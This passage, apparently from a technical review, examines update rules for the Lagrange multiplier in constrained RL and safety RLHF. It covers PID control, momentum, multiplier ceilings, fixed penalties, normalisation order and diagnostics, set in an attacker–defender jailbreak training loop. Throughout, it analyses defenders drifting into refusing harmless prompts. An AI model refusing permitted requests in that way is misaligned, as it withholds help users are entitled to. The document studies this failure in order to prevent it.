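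### Results with simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. In one task with a four-legged robot, they used K_I = 0.01 and cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Costs oscillated under the ordinary rule, and adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations.

In a second task, they varied K_I over several powers of ten. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. For K_I below 0.1, the proportional term also reduced total violation, averaged over four runs per setting, in all four environments they compared. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the example they plot.

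A large K_I can also flatten the cost curve without a proportional term. With K_I = 0.1, the cost no longer oscillated, but λ swung so sharply that training kept switching between optimizing almost only for reward and almost only for cost, and the robot ended with less reward. A steady cost curve is therefore weak evidence that λ is stable, so developers using constrained RLHF would need to plot λ too.

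Other researchers have found smaller benefits. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary rule, even after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). A difference in K_P may explain part of the disagreement, since *Saute RL* reports a value of 0.1, while Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 in their main comparisons with the ordinary rule.

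The gains also take work to choose. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later set of robot tasks, warns that λ oscillates when K_P is too large and reacts to noise when K_D is too large. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tried 30 combinations of gains, with five runs each, on a simulated ball that had to stay inside a boundary and keep its speed between two limits. Only a narrow range of values, such as K_I = 0.001, kept costs fairly stable near their limits. They suggest that the robustness seen with one constraint weakens when several interact. Their curves average over all settings of the other two gains, so a few bad combinations could make a good value of K_I look worse than it is. The finding still matters for any defender with separate limits on harm and false refusals.

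Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the remaining oscillations to this sensitivity and to delay. They use active disturbance rejection control, an engineering method that estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and report up to 74 percent fewer violations. An attacker's new prompts are also an outside disturbance. But if the method compensates by raising λ whenever J rises, then, like the ordinary rule, it could not distinguish a stronger attack from a weaker defender.

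### Why momentum makes the swings worse

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, dropped the derivative term and applied the proportional term to a moving average of violations. Without the averaging, each update changes λ by

K_I g + K_P(g − previous g)

With the gains used above, when the violation falls from 3 to 2, λ changes by 0.08 − 0.3 = −0.22. The multiplier decreases even though the constraint is still violated, because the violation is shrinking fast enough. The ordinary rule would have increased λ by 0.08.

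The formula also explains why momentum, a common way to speed up neural network training, is a poor choice for λ. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that its two standard forms are special cases of their controller, and that ordinary positive momentum corresponds to a negative K_P. This raises the update to λ when the violation is shrinking and lowers it when the violation is growing, the opposite of what damping requires. Adam, which OmniSafe allows for updating λ, also uses momentum, and it oscillated in their test on a small classification problem.

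In their largest experiment, they trained an image classifier in which each layer could keep at most 30 percent of its channels active. Keeping fewer channels active than the limit allows lowers accuracy, much as excessive caution makes a defender less helpful.

| Rule for λ | Test accuracy | Layers' distance from the limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.1% | 5.2 to 27.8 below |
| positive momentum | 82.5% | 2.3 to 26.3 below |
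| reset λ to zero once the limit holds | 85.3% | 0 to 1.2 above |
| proportional and integral | 86.2% | 1.7 below to 0.1 above |

These are averages over five runs. In a version with one limit for the whole network, raising K_P damped the overshoot, but raising it too far made the network stop short of the limit and end in violation.

### Letting old violations fade

The third rule in the table resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds, which removes the build-up completely. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that the rule depends on an exact measurement of the constraint. One lucky batch of 16 noisy harm costs, or a brief lull in the attacks, could erase a multiplier that the defender still needs.

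*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) limits the build-up more gently. Its authors were concerned with tight constraints and unsafe starting policies, which make the sum grow quickly. They replaced the sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(g − I)

With w = 0.1 and K_I = 1, the first update matches the earlier example with α = 0.1. After ten updates at a violation of 1, the integral term has added 0.65 to λ instead of 1, and it can never add more than 1. A slack of 0.2 then removes the 0.65 in 14 updates. However, the average also fades when the violation is zero. This term alone could keep λ at 1 only if the violation stayed at 1, so the constraint would never hold.

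*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar fade to solve another problem. The standard guarantee for the ordinary method applies to a policy picked at random from all those produced during training, not to the last one. A defender that alternates between answering everything and refusing everything could meet the harm limit on average, but the released model would do one or the other, depending on when training stopped.

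In the notation used here, their rule for λ is

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + ηg

where η is the step size and τ sets the strength of the fade. λ also stays between zero and a fixed maximum. The policy gets a matching bonus for keeping its choices spread out. Together, the two changes pull the policy and λ towards a single solution, and Müller and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for a suitable choice of η and τ. The drift penalty in constrained RLHF somewhat resembles the bonus for the policy, but the usual update for λ has no fade.

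When λ stops changing, this rule leaves a violation of τλ, which is only 0.02 when λ = 2 and τ = 0.01. But with τ this small, λ fades very slowly. If η = 0.1 and there is no violation or slack, it takes nearly 700 updates to halve. A larger τ speeds this up but leaves a larger violation. The proof assumes a small problem that stays the same, so it doesn't show whether the last policy would settle while an attacker is still learning.

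A third option is to cut λ by a fixed percentage whenever the constraint holds, so that the rate of decrease doesn't depend on the amount of slack. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) do this in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, and raise λ in proportion to the average violation when the constraint is violated. In the example with indistinguishable prompts, slack could not exceed 0.15, so the additive rule needed at least 36 updates to lower λ from 3.83 to 1.14. Cutting λ by 10 percent per update would take 12.

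Their controller for a hybrid vehicle's engine and battery met its final-charge target 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.4 percent for the ordinary Lagrangian method with PPO. But the controller also ranks its attempts by whether they met the target, so the result does not isolate the effect of the fade. Their rule lowers λ only when every attempt in the batch meets the constraint. If a defender gave even a few harmful responses in each batch, λ would never fall, so developers would have to base the decision to lower it on mean cost instead.

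### When a stronger attack calls for a lower multiplier

The simplified model kept λ*, the multiplier that the constraint needs, fixed. In the example with indistinguishable prompts, λ* fell from 2.33 to 1.14 when the harm of a bad answer tripled, while the measured violation was +0.30. A positive violation raises λ, so in that case a proportional or derivative term pushes λ further in the wrong direction.

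A proportional term allows a smaller integral gain, which limits how far λ builds up. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.05, ten updates at a violation of 0.30 raise λ to 2.78, compared with 3.83 under the additive rule with α = 0.5. But λ then needs about 159 updates to fall to 1.14, because the small integral gain also slows its decrease. Even at λ = 2.33, a defender that adapted fully would answer only 0.1 percent of prompts.

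A different idea from Stooke and colleagues looks more useful here. They noticed that multiplying all rewards by 10 changes the λ that a problem needs, although the best policy stays the same. To prevent this, they multiply the cost part of each policy update by

size of the reward gradient ÷ size of the cost gradient

so that at λ = 1 reward and cost always pull equally hard. In a robot task, learning then went almost identically with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

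The same correction would cancel a change in the scale of harm costs. In the worked example, tripling the harm triples the cost gradient, so the correction factor falls to a third and the change raises the penalty only through the multiplier. The rescaled multiplier has to rise from 1 to about 1.46 to meet the constraint, and a positive violation pushes it up. This calculation assumes the defender chooses only how often to answer. In a real network the reward and cost gradients also point in different directions, so the correction would be less exact.

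### Normalising reward and cost separately

In GRPO, whether the scale of the costs affects the update depends on whether training combines reward and cost before or after normalising them. Training can combine them into r − λc and then divide by the standard deviation within each group of responses, or it can normalise each separately and then combine them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods.

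Suppose training limits both harm and false refusals, each with its own multiplier, and all three scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows each score's weight in the update when the multiplier on harm rises from 1 to 5 and the other stays at 1.

| Order of operations | Multiplier on harm | Reward | Harm | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| combine, then normalise | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
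| combine, then normalise | 5 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| normalise, then combine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| normalise, then combine | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

When training combines the scores before normalizing them, the multiplier on harm is part of the shared denominator. Raising the multiplier fivefold increases the weight on harm by only two thirds and cuts the other two weights by two thirds. The denominator also depends on how widely the scores vary in each group and how they correlate, so the same λ produces different weights on different prompts, and an attacker that changes the prompts also changes the weights.

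Girgis and colleagues normalise first. They also make the weights on reward and all the constraints sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the others, but by an amount that no longer depends on the group.

They tested both orders in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava and running low on battery at most 1 percent of the time. Combining first drove both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Normalising first let the rates rise towards their limits, so the agent used the risk it was allowed. For a defender, the first result would correspond to excessive refusal at a low λ, which a chart of λ alone would not show.

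The same comparison on language models used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short solutions, and the constraints required correct answers in the right format.

| Model size | Correct, combine first | Correct, normalise first | Correct, PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

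The 7-billion-parameter model that combined first wrote solutions less than half as long as the one that normalised first, and apparently became less accurate as it became briefer. In a driving benchmark, normalising first raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder synthetic ones. These experiments are the closest to language model safety training among the tests of update rules, but they include no attacker or harm score.

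Normalising first should also reduce double counting. If an attack triples every harm cost in a group, the standard deviation triples too, and the normalised costs stay the same. This fits Han's finding that λ regained its influence when reward and cost were normalised separately.

Separate normalisation has a serious drawback with a continuous cost model. If a group contains only two kinds of response, a direct answer and a refusal, normalisation makes the gap in reward and the gap in cost equally large, whatever they were before. Refusing then becomes better on every such prompt once the weight on cost exceeds the weight on reward. The two prompts in the earlier example, with break-even multipliers of 0.8 and 4, would both have a break-even of 1. Even a harmless answer with a cost of −2.9, against −3 for a refusal, would be penalised as heavily as a harmful one.

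Girgis and colleagues score each constraint only as met or broken. If harm were scored that way, the harmless answer and the refusal would both get zero, so harm scores would not vary within the group and λ would have no effect on it. A defender trained this way would probably need the same kind of score.

### How fast should each part move?

Noise limits how quickly λ can react. In the earlier example with 16 responses per batch, the measured mean cost was typically off by 1 point, so the difference between two successive batches is typically off by about 1.4. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so these errors do not cancel, and they add an apparent rise averaging 0.56 per update even when the true mean cost is constant. A moving average over 128 costs cuts this to about 0.07. Stooke and colleagues smoothed their proportional and derivative terms for this reason. When Sohrabi and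 colleagues left out the smoothing on a task with noisy constraints, a larger K_P made the multipliers noisier and training unstable.

Smoothing adds delay, which works against damping. In the simplified model, when the ordinary rule uses an average over eight batches, the swings grow over time at α = 0.04 but still die away at α = 0.01. A longer average therefore needs a smaller step size, which makes λ react more slowly to an attack that really requires a higher multiplier.

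As earlier sections explain, the violation is a reliable signal only if the defender adapts faster than λ changes and the attacker changes the prompts no faster than the defender can adapt. The safest order is therefore for the defender to adapt fastest, the multiplier more slowly and the attacker slowest. PID control works against this order by design, since its extra terms make λ change quickly. Stooke and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the theory does not need to assume a slow multiplier.

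Freezing the attacker between phases is a simple way to enforce the order. In the simplified model, a frozen phase would have to last about 50 updates under the ordinary rule for the violation to settle, but only about 20 with a proportional term. If the attacker resumes sooner, the cost shifts again while λ is still swinging from the last shift. Long phases may also make the defender refuse more harmless prompts, as MAGIC's did when its attacker stayed frozen.

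### What would have to hold against an attacker

The results for PID control and for the rule that fades when the constraint holds come from simulated robots, vehicles and similar control tasks. Sohrabi and colleagues trained classifiers, and Müller and colleagues studied small problems with a known structure. In all of this work, the task stays the same during training. For example, Safety Gym places hazards at random in each episode but does not learn to place them where the robot is weakest.

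For the results to carry over, harm would have to fall soon after λ rises, and helpfulness would have to recover just as quickly after λ falls. Sohrabi and colleagues state the assumption behind every controller of this kind: raising the multiplier lowers the violation, and lowering the multiplier increases it. A robot that has become too cautious still moves around and can rediscover the reward, but a defender that answers 0.1 percent of prompts produces almost no answers to reinforce, so J would barely respond to a falling λ.

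This makes the high, brief peaks in λ under PID control riskier for a language model. PPO limits how far one update can move the defender, so a peak that lasts one or two updates may do little damage. But an attacker that found a new tactic every few updates would set off one peak after another, and the defender could drift into refusal before λ came down.

The length of training matters too. Stooke and colleagues trained one of their simulated robots for 40 million steps, which leaves plenty of time for λ to settle. Han's runs had 80 training steps. If λ took 50 updates to settle after a shift in cost, as in the simplified model, it would spend most of an 80-step run recovering from a single new attack.

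## What does a ceiling on the multiplier gain and give up?

A multiplier ceiling is a fixed upper limit on λ. It stops a long violation from raising the weight on harm cost indefinitely, and λ then has less far to fall once the defender has adapted. But mean cost J may stay permanently above the threshold b if meeting the constraint requires a larger λ than the ceiling allows. No attacker–defender experiment has compared ceilings, so the evidence comes from theory, control tasks and training on fixed prompts.

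### How large can the optimal multiplier be?

Let R* be the mean reward of the best policy that meets the constraint, and λ* the optimal multiplier. Under strict feasibility, R* is also the highest score that any policy can reach on the Lagrangian when λ = λ*. Now take a cautious policy with mean reward R₀ and slack s. Its Lagrangian score is R₀ + λ*s, which cannot exceed R*. Rearranging gives a bound:

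λ* ≤ (R* − R₀) / s

The optimal multiplier is at most the reward lost by moving to the cautious policy, divided by that policy's slack. If training subtracts a drift penalty from the reward, both R* and R₀ include that penalty. Suppose b is −1, and blanket refusal has a mean cost of −3 and earns 10 points less than the best allowed policy. The slack is 2, so λ* is at most 10/2 = 5, and a ceiling of 5 is high enough to enforce the constraint.

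Any policy with slack gives a valid bound, and some give a tighter bound than blanket refusal does. For example, a policy that refused only suspicious prompts might lose 3 points of reward and have a slack of 1.5, so λ* would be at most 2.

An attack can raise the bound on λ*. If the cost model reacts to trigger words, refusals of new prompts might score −2 instead of −3. This would halve the slack of blanket refusal from 2 to 1 and double the bound from 5 to 10. A ceiling of 5 may then be too low to enforce the constraint, but it could still be enough because λ* can be well below its bound.

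A stronger attack can also lower the bound. In the example with indistinguishable prompts, blanket refusal always has a slack of 0.15. When the harm of a bad answer triples, the best allowed policy loses most of its reward, so refusing gives up less reward. The bound falls from about 3.3 to 1.4, and λ* falls from 2.33 to 1.14.

Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, use the bound to set the ceiling. They replace the reward gap with the largest total reward possible and find the largest possible slack by training a policy for safety alone. For single exchanges with rewards between 0 and 1, λ* is then at most 1 divided by that slack. They set the ceiling at twice this bound.

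The extra room matters because their limit on average violation has the ceiling minus λ* in its denominator. If λ* is 5, raising the ceiling from 5.5 to 10 makes the limit five to six times tighter, even after allowing for the larger errors that a higher ceiling permits. A doubled ceiling also helps against an attacker, because the slack can halve before λ* could exceed the ceiling.

Other settings still matter when the multiplier has a ceiling. In a small grid world, Jain and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient method's results varied widely with its settings, and in their theory both step sizes depend on properties of the problem. They replaced the gradient updates with a coin-betting method that has no step size to choose, and its results varied much less.

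### What happens when the ceiling binds

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under strict feasibility, restricting the multiplier to a bounded set leaves the constrained problem unchanged as long as the set contains an optimal multiplier. If the ceiling U is below λ*, training solves a different problem. The Lagrangian method picks the λ between 0 and U that lowers the objective most, which is U when the constraint is broken and zero when there is slack. The problem becomes:

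maximise mean reward − U × max(0, J − b)

The ceiling turns a firm limit on harm into a penalty of U points of reward for each point of harm above the limit. Training stops reducing harm once removing another point would lower reward by more than U points.

The table applies three ceilings to the example with indistinguishable prompts, where the harm limit is 0.15. The last two columns assume that harm per bad answer has tripled and that the violation has pushed λ to its ceiling before the defender adapts.

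| Ceiling | Answer rate before | Harm before | Answer rate after | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.26 | 27% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.23 | 4% | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.04% | 0.0004 |

Before the attack improves, the defender can meet the harm limit only with the ceiling of 2.5, because doing so requires a λ of 2.33. After the attack improves, that ceiling doesn't prevent the defender from collapsing into refusal. The ceiling of 1 keeps the defender answering, but harm exceeds the limit both before and after the attack improves.

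Even so, the ceiling of 2.5 shortens recovery. Without it, λ reached 3.83 in the earlier calculation, and the additive rule needed at least 36 updates to bring it back to 1.14. Starting from 2.5, the rule needs at least 19.

A ceiling limits only λ, but the defender responds to the penalty, which is λ times the harm cost. If an attack triples the harm cost, the penalty can be three times as large under the same ceiling. Developers who want to limit the push towards refusal would do better to cap the penalty itself, or to rescale costs as Stooke and colleagues do and then cap the rescaled multiplier.

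### Ceilings in use

The PKU-Alignment run script that caps λ at 5, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, also sets the threshold at 0 and the multiplier step size α at 0.1, at least 2.5 times the α used in any of the three published rounds. If λ started at 1 and the violation stayed at 3, λ would reach the ceiling on the fourth update under the logarithmic rule.

At λ = 5, cost already makes up a nominal 83 percent of each policy update. Refusing is also the better choice for every prompt with a break-even multiplier below 5, including the harmless question from the earlier example, which had a break-even of 4. The ceiling therefore seems more useful as protection against runaway growth in λ, and the sudden crash that can follow, than as a way to prevent needless refusals. Under the logarithmic rule, a slack of 3 would reduce λ from 5 to about 1.1 in one update, and λ can soon recover from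 that level.

The type of ceiling affects how quickly λ can come back down. Moskovitz and colleagues bounded their multipliers with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. A smooth bound like this can keep λ near its ceiling long after a violation has ended.

Suppose λ = 5 × tanh(z) sets the ceiling and training adjusts z by gradient steps. At λ = 4.95, the slope of tanh is only 2 percent of its value at zero. The slope scales both the step in z and the resulting change in λ, so the same slack moves λ about 2,500 times more slowly than it would near zero. Clipping instead caps the stored value at 5, so the first update with slack lowers it at full speed. This difference could determine whether the defender starts answering again after a cost shift.

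Developers can also set the ceiling by measuring how much it lowers performance. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* for agents in a grid world, two navigation tasks and two simulated running tasks. The trained network stays fixed, and at test time λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it did not.

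The ceiling was chosen by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and taking the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75 percent of its return at λ = 0. The agent at λ = 0 already receives its remaining budget as an input, so this baseline is not an unconstrained policy. The ceiling came out at 1, 10 or 30 depending on the task, which suggests that a ceiling from one setting is a poor guide to another. On average, λ peaked at between a quarter and a half of the ceiling and then declined slowly.

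For a defender, an equivalent rule would keep 75 percent of the answers to harmless prompts. In the example with indistinguishable prompts, the defender answers 97 percent of prompts at λ = 0, and the rule sets the ceiling at about 1.7. That ceiling is too low to meet the harm limit even before the attack improves. Once harm triples, a defender at that ceiling answers under 2 percent of prompts, and the ceiling would have to drop to about 0.56 to keep 75 percent of the harmless answers again. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test on the attacker's latest prompts.

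### A fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier

Developers could also fix λ instead of learning it. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights and none matched the learned multiplier, but those weights applied even when the model was already within the limit.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a method, CS-RLHF, that applies a fixed penalty only when mean cost exceeds the threshold:

maximise mean reward − λ × max(0, J − b)

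A learned multiplier with a ceiling of λ solves this same problem. Training reaches the solution differently, because a learned multiplier changes gradually while CS-RLHF's weight is either zero or λ.

The paper's main criticisms of learned multipliers are that they take work to tune, make training unstable, and have guarantees that apply to an average over all the policies produced during training, which nobody can compute for a large language model. Müller and colleagues answer the last criticism for small, unchanging problems by proving that the final policy can converge. The paper also argues that an average guarantee leaves models open to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). But CS-RLHF also limits an average, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

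Its theorem concerns the ideal solution to the penalised problem. If no reward exceeds R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, that solution earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the threshold, and its mean cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. In the proof, a policy that exceeded the threshold by more than ε would incur a penalty larger than R_max, so its score (reward minus penalty) would be below zero. The best policy within the threshold incurs no penalty, so its score is at least zero.

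The last step assumes that rewards are never negative, but the theorem does not state this assumption. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument works only if λ is twice as large. The guarantee is also weak at the values of λ used in practice. CS-RLHF's cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, and its listed settings include a λ of 20. If rewards reached 10, the theorem would allow mean cost to exceed the threshold by 0.5, which is half the cost scale.

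Under strict feasibility, the earlier bound gives a stronger result. For any fixed λ above λ*, the penalty for violating the constraint outweighs the reward gained, so the ideal policy stays within the threshold. With a reward gap of 10 and a slack of 0.3, a λ above about 33 is enough. An attack that reduces the slack raises both this figure and the ceiling that a learned multiplier needs.

### How strong is the evidence for CS-RLHF?

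CS-RLHF changed both the penalty and the cost model, so the most useful test varies them separately. For each of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, human evaluators judged one response from each trained model.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe responses | Safe and helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed, above the threshold only | 67.5% | 62.5% |
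| CS-RLHF | learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed, above the threshold only | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. Measured with the WildGuard classifier, the gains were 10.5 and 25.5 points. The added safety did not reduce helpfulness in a wider comparison on 1,172 prompts, where people preferred CS-RLHF's response for helpfulness 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times, with 67 ties.

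These results are encouraging for fixed penalties, but they do not show that learning λ was the problem. The table gives one figure for each combination and does not show how much results vary across repeated runs. With 200 prompts, the 10.5-point gain is only about twice its sampling error. The fixed λ of 20 also differs in size from the learned multiplier, so a higher ceiling or a stricter threshold might have produced a similar gain while still learning λ.

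A second test has the same problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared a λ that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. The varying λ moved nearly half of the unsafe jailbreak responses into the safe region, while the fixed λ moved all of them but left many responses with low helpfulness scores. The paper attributes the weaker safety to unstable updates, but the varying λ never exceeded a third of the fixed value. The result mainly shows that a heavy penalty can make a model safe and unhelpful.

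The listed settings also raise doubt because they give thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, although the cost model's scores cannot be negative. If training applied those thresholds to those scores, every batch would exceed them and the penalty would never switch off. CS-RLHF would then have used an ordinary fixed weight, and its results would not show the effect of applying the penalty only above the threshold.

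None of these tests included an attacker that learned during training. The paper acknowledges that its models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve, and it lists finding an adaptive but stable way to set λ as future work.

### Switching the penalty on and off

A penalty that switches off below the threshold depends only on current harm, which could be an advantage after a cost shift. In the worked example, a learned multiplier stays high after the defender has adapted and drives the answer rate far below the permitted 17 percent. A switching penalty pushes hard towards refusal while harm is above 0.15 and stops as soon as harm falls below it. If each update moves the defender only a little, the answer rate should settle near 17 percent.

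Large updates or delayed measurements would spoil this. At a weight of 20, refusing scores higher than any answer with a break-even multiplier below 20, so a few extra updates at that weight could remove most useful answers. Once the penalty is off, only the reward pulls the defender back towards answering, and that pull is weak when the defender rarely answers.

When batch measurements are noisy, the average penalty changes gradually as the true mean cost nears the threshold, instead of switching fully on or off. Suppose meeting the constraint requires an average penalty weight of 2.33, and the weight is 20 when the penalty is active. The penalty must then be active in about 12 percent of batches. If batch means are typically off by 1 point, this happens when the true mean cost is about 1.2 points below the threshold. Noise therefore makes the defender more cautious than the threshold requires,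 and larger batches reduce the effect.

CRPO, one of the methods Jain and colleagues used for comparison, switches more sharply. It improves reward alone while the constraint holds and reduces cost alone while it is broken. In their grid world, CRPO's results varied widely with its settings, as did those of the ordinary gradient method. The recovery phase in Castiglioni and colleagues' algorithm also drops reward from the objective, but the algorithm never switches back.

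### Reading a multiplier stuck at its ceiling

Reaching the ceiling is not a fault in itself. In Ji and colleagues' run, λ reached its limit early and later came down. A multiplier that stays there needs an explanation, and the curve of λ cannot provide one, because several causes produce the same curve:

- The threshold is lower than any policy can reach on the current prompts.
- The ceiling is below the λ that the constraint needs.
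- The attacker has found better prompts, and the defender has not yet adapted.
- The cost model gives high scores to harmless responses.

The refusal rate gives an early clue to whether raising the ceiling would help. If the defender refuses nearly everything and λ is still at its ceiling, refusals themselves must score above the threshold, so a higher ceiling would not help. In an example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a user asks how to get sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses and calls the method dangerous and unethical, yet Safe RLHF's cost model scores the refusal as unsafe.

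The same paper suggests that such errors could be common. In its test of 1,000 responses, Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all 534 unsafe ones, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. With that many errors, even a perfectly safe defender could fail to meet a threshold of zero. The cost model's overall accuracy was 58 percent, far below the 85 to 96 percent that Dai and colleagues measured for their own cost models. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs, so the figure of 422 needs independent confirmation.

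The paper attributes the problem to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. Training on ranked pairs can push the cost of the less safe of two safe responses above zero, which marks it as unsafe. As each prompt gets more responses, the number of these comparisons grows faster than the number of safety labels. In the paper's worked example, the comparisons outweigh the labels at about two comparisons per label, which takes five responses per prompt. Two responses per prompt give half a comparison per label, so the example would not apply.

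Four further measurements would help to separate the causes:

| Measurement | Threshold out of reach | Ceiling too low | Attacker has improved | Faulty cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of written refusals to current prompts | above b | below b | below b | often above b |
| Current defender's mean cost on saved prompts | varies | usually above b | below b | varies |
| Independent judge's view of high-cost responses | varies | harmful | harmful | mostly harmless |
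| Mean cost after freezing the attacker and holding λ | stays above b | stays above b | falls below b | usually stays above b |

The first two need no training, so developers can run them as soon as λ reaches its ceiling. If the cost model gives refusals low scores, the threshold is reachable. If it gives them high scores, the threshold may still be reachable, because another kind of safe response might score lower. The independent judge matters most in this second case, since only a separate opinion can distinguish an overly strict threshold from a cost model that misreads refusals. Such a judge exposed the fault in Han's test with inflated scores.

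Freezing the attacker and holding λ fixed shows whether the defender just needs more time. If J falls below b, the existing multiplier was sufficient and may be too high. If J stays above b although refusals score well and the judge confirms the harm, developers can repeat the frozen run with λ doubled. If J then falls below b, the ceiling was too low. If J doesn't change, that suggests λ no longer affects training, as happened in Han's runs when normalisation cancelled it.

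A higher λ can increase harm. In one of Kwon and colleagues' running tasks, the learned multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0 to 18.4 percent, but the average excess cost rose from 1.56 to 2.23. In the frozen runs, researchers should therefore record how severe the remaining failures are as well as how often they happen. They should also track false refusals on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, since a doubled λ could bring J below b by making the defender refuse those harmless prompts.
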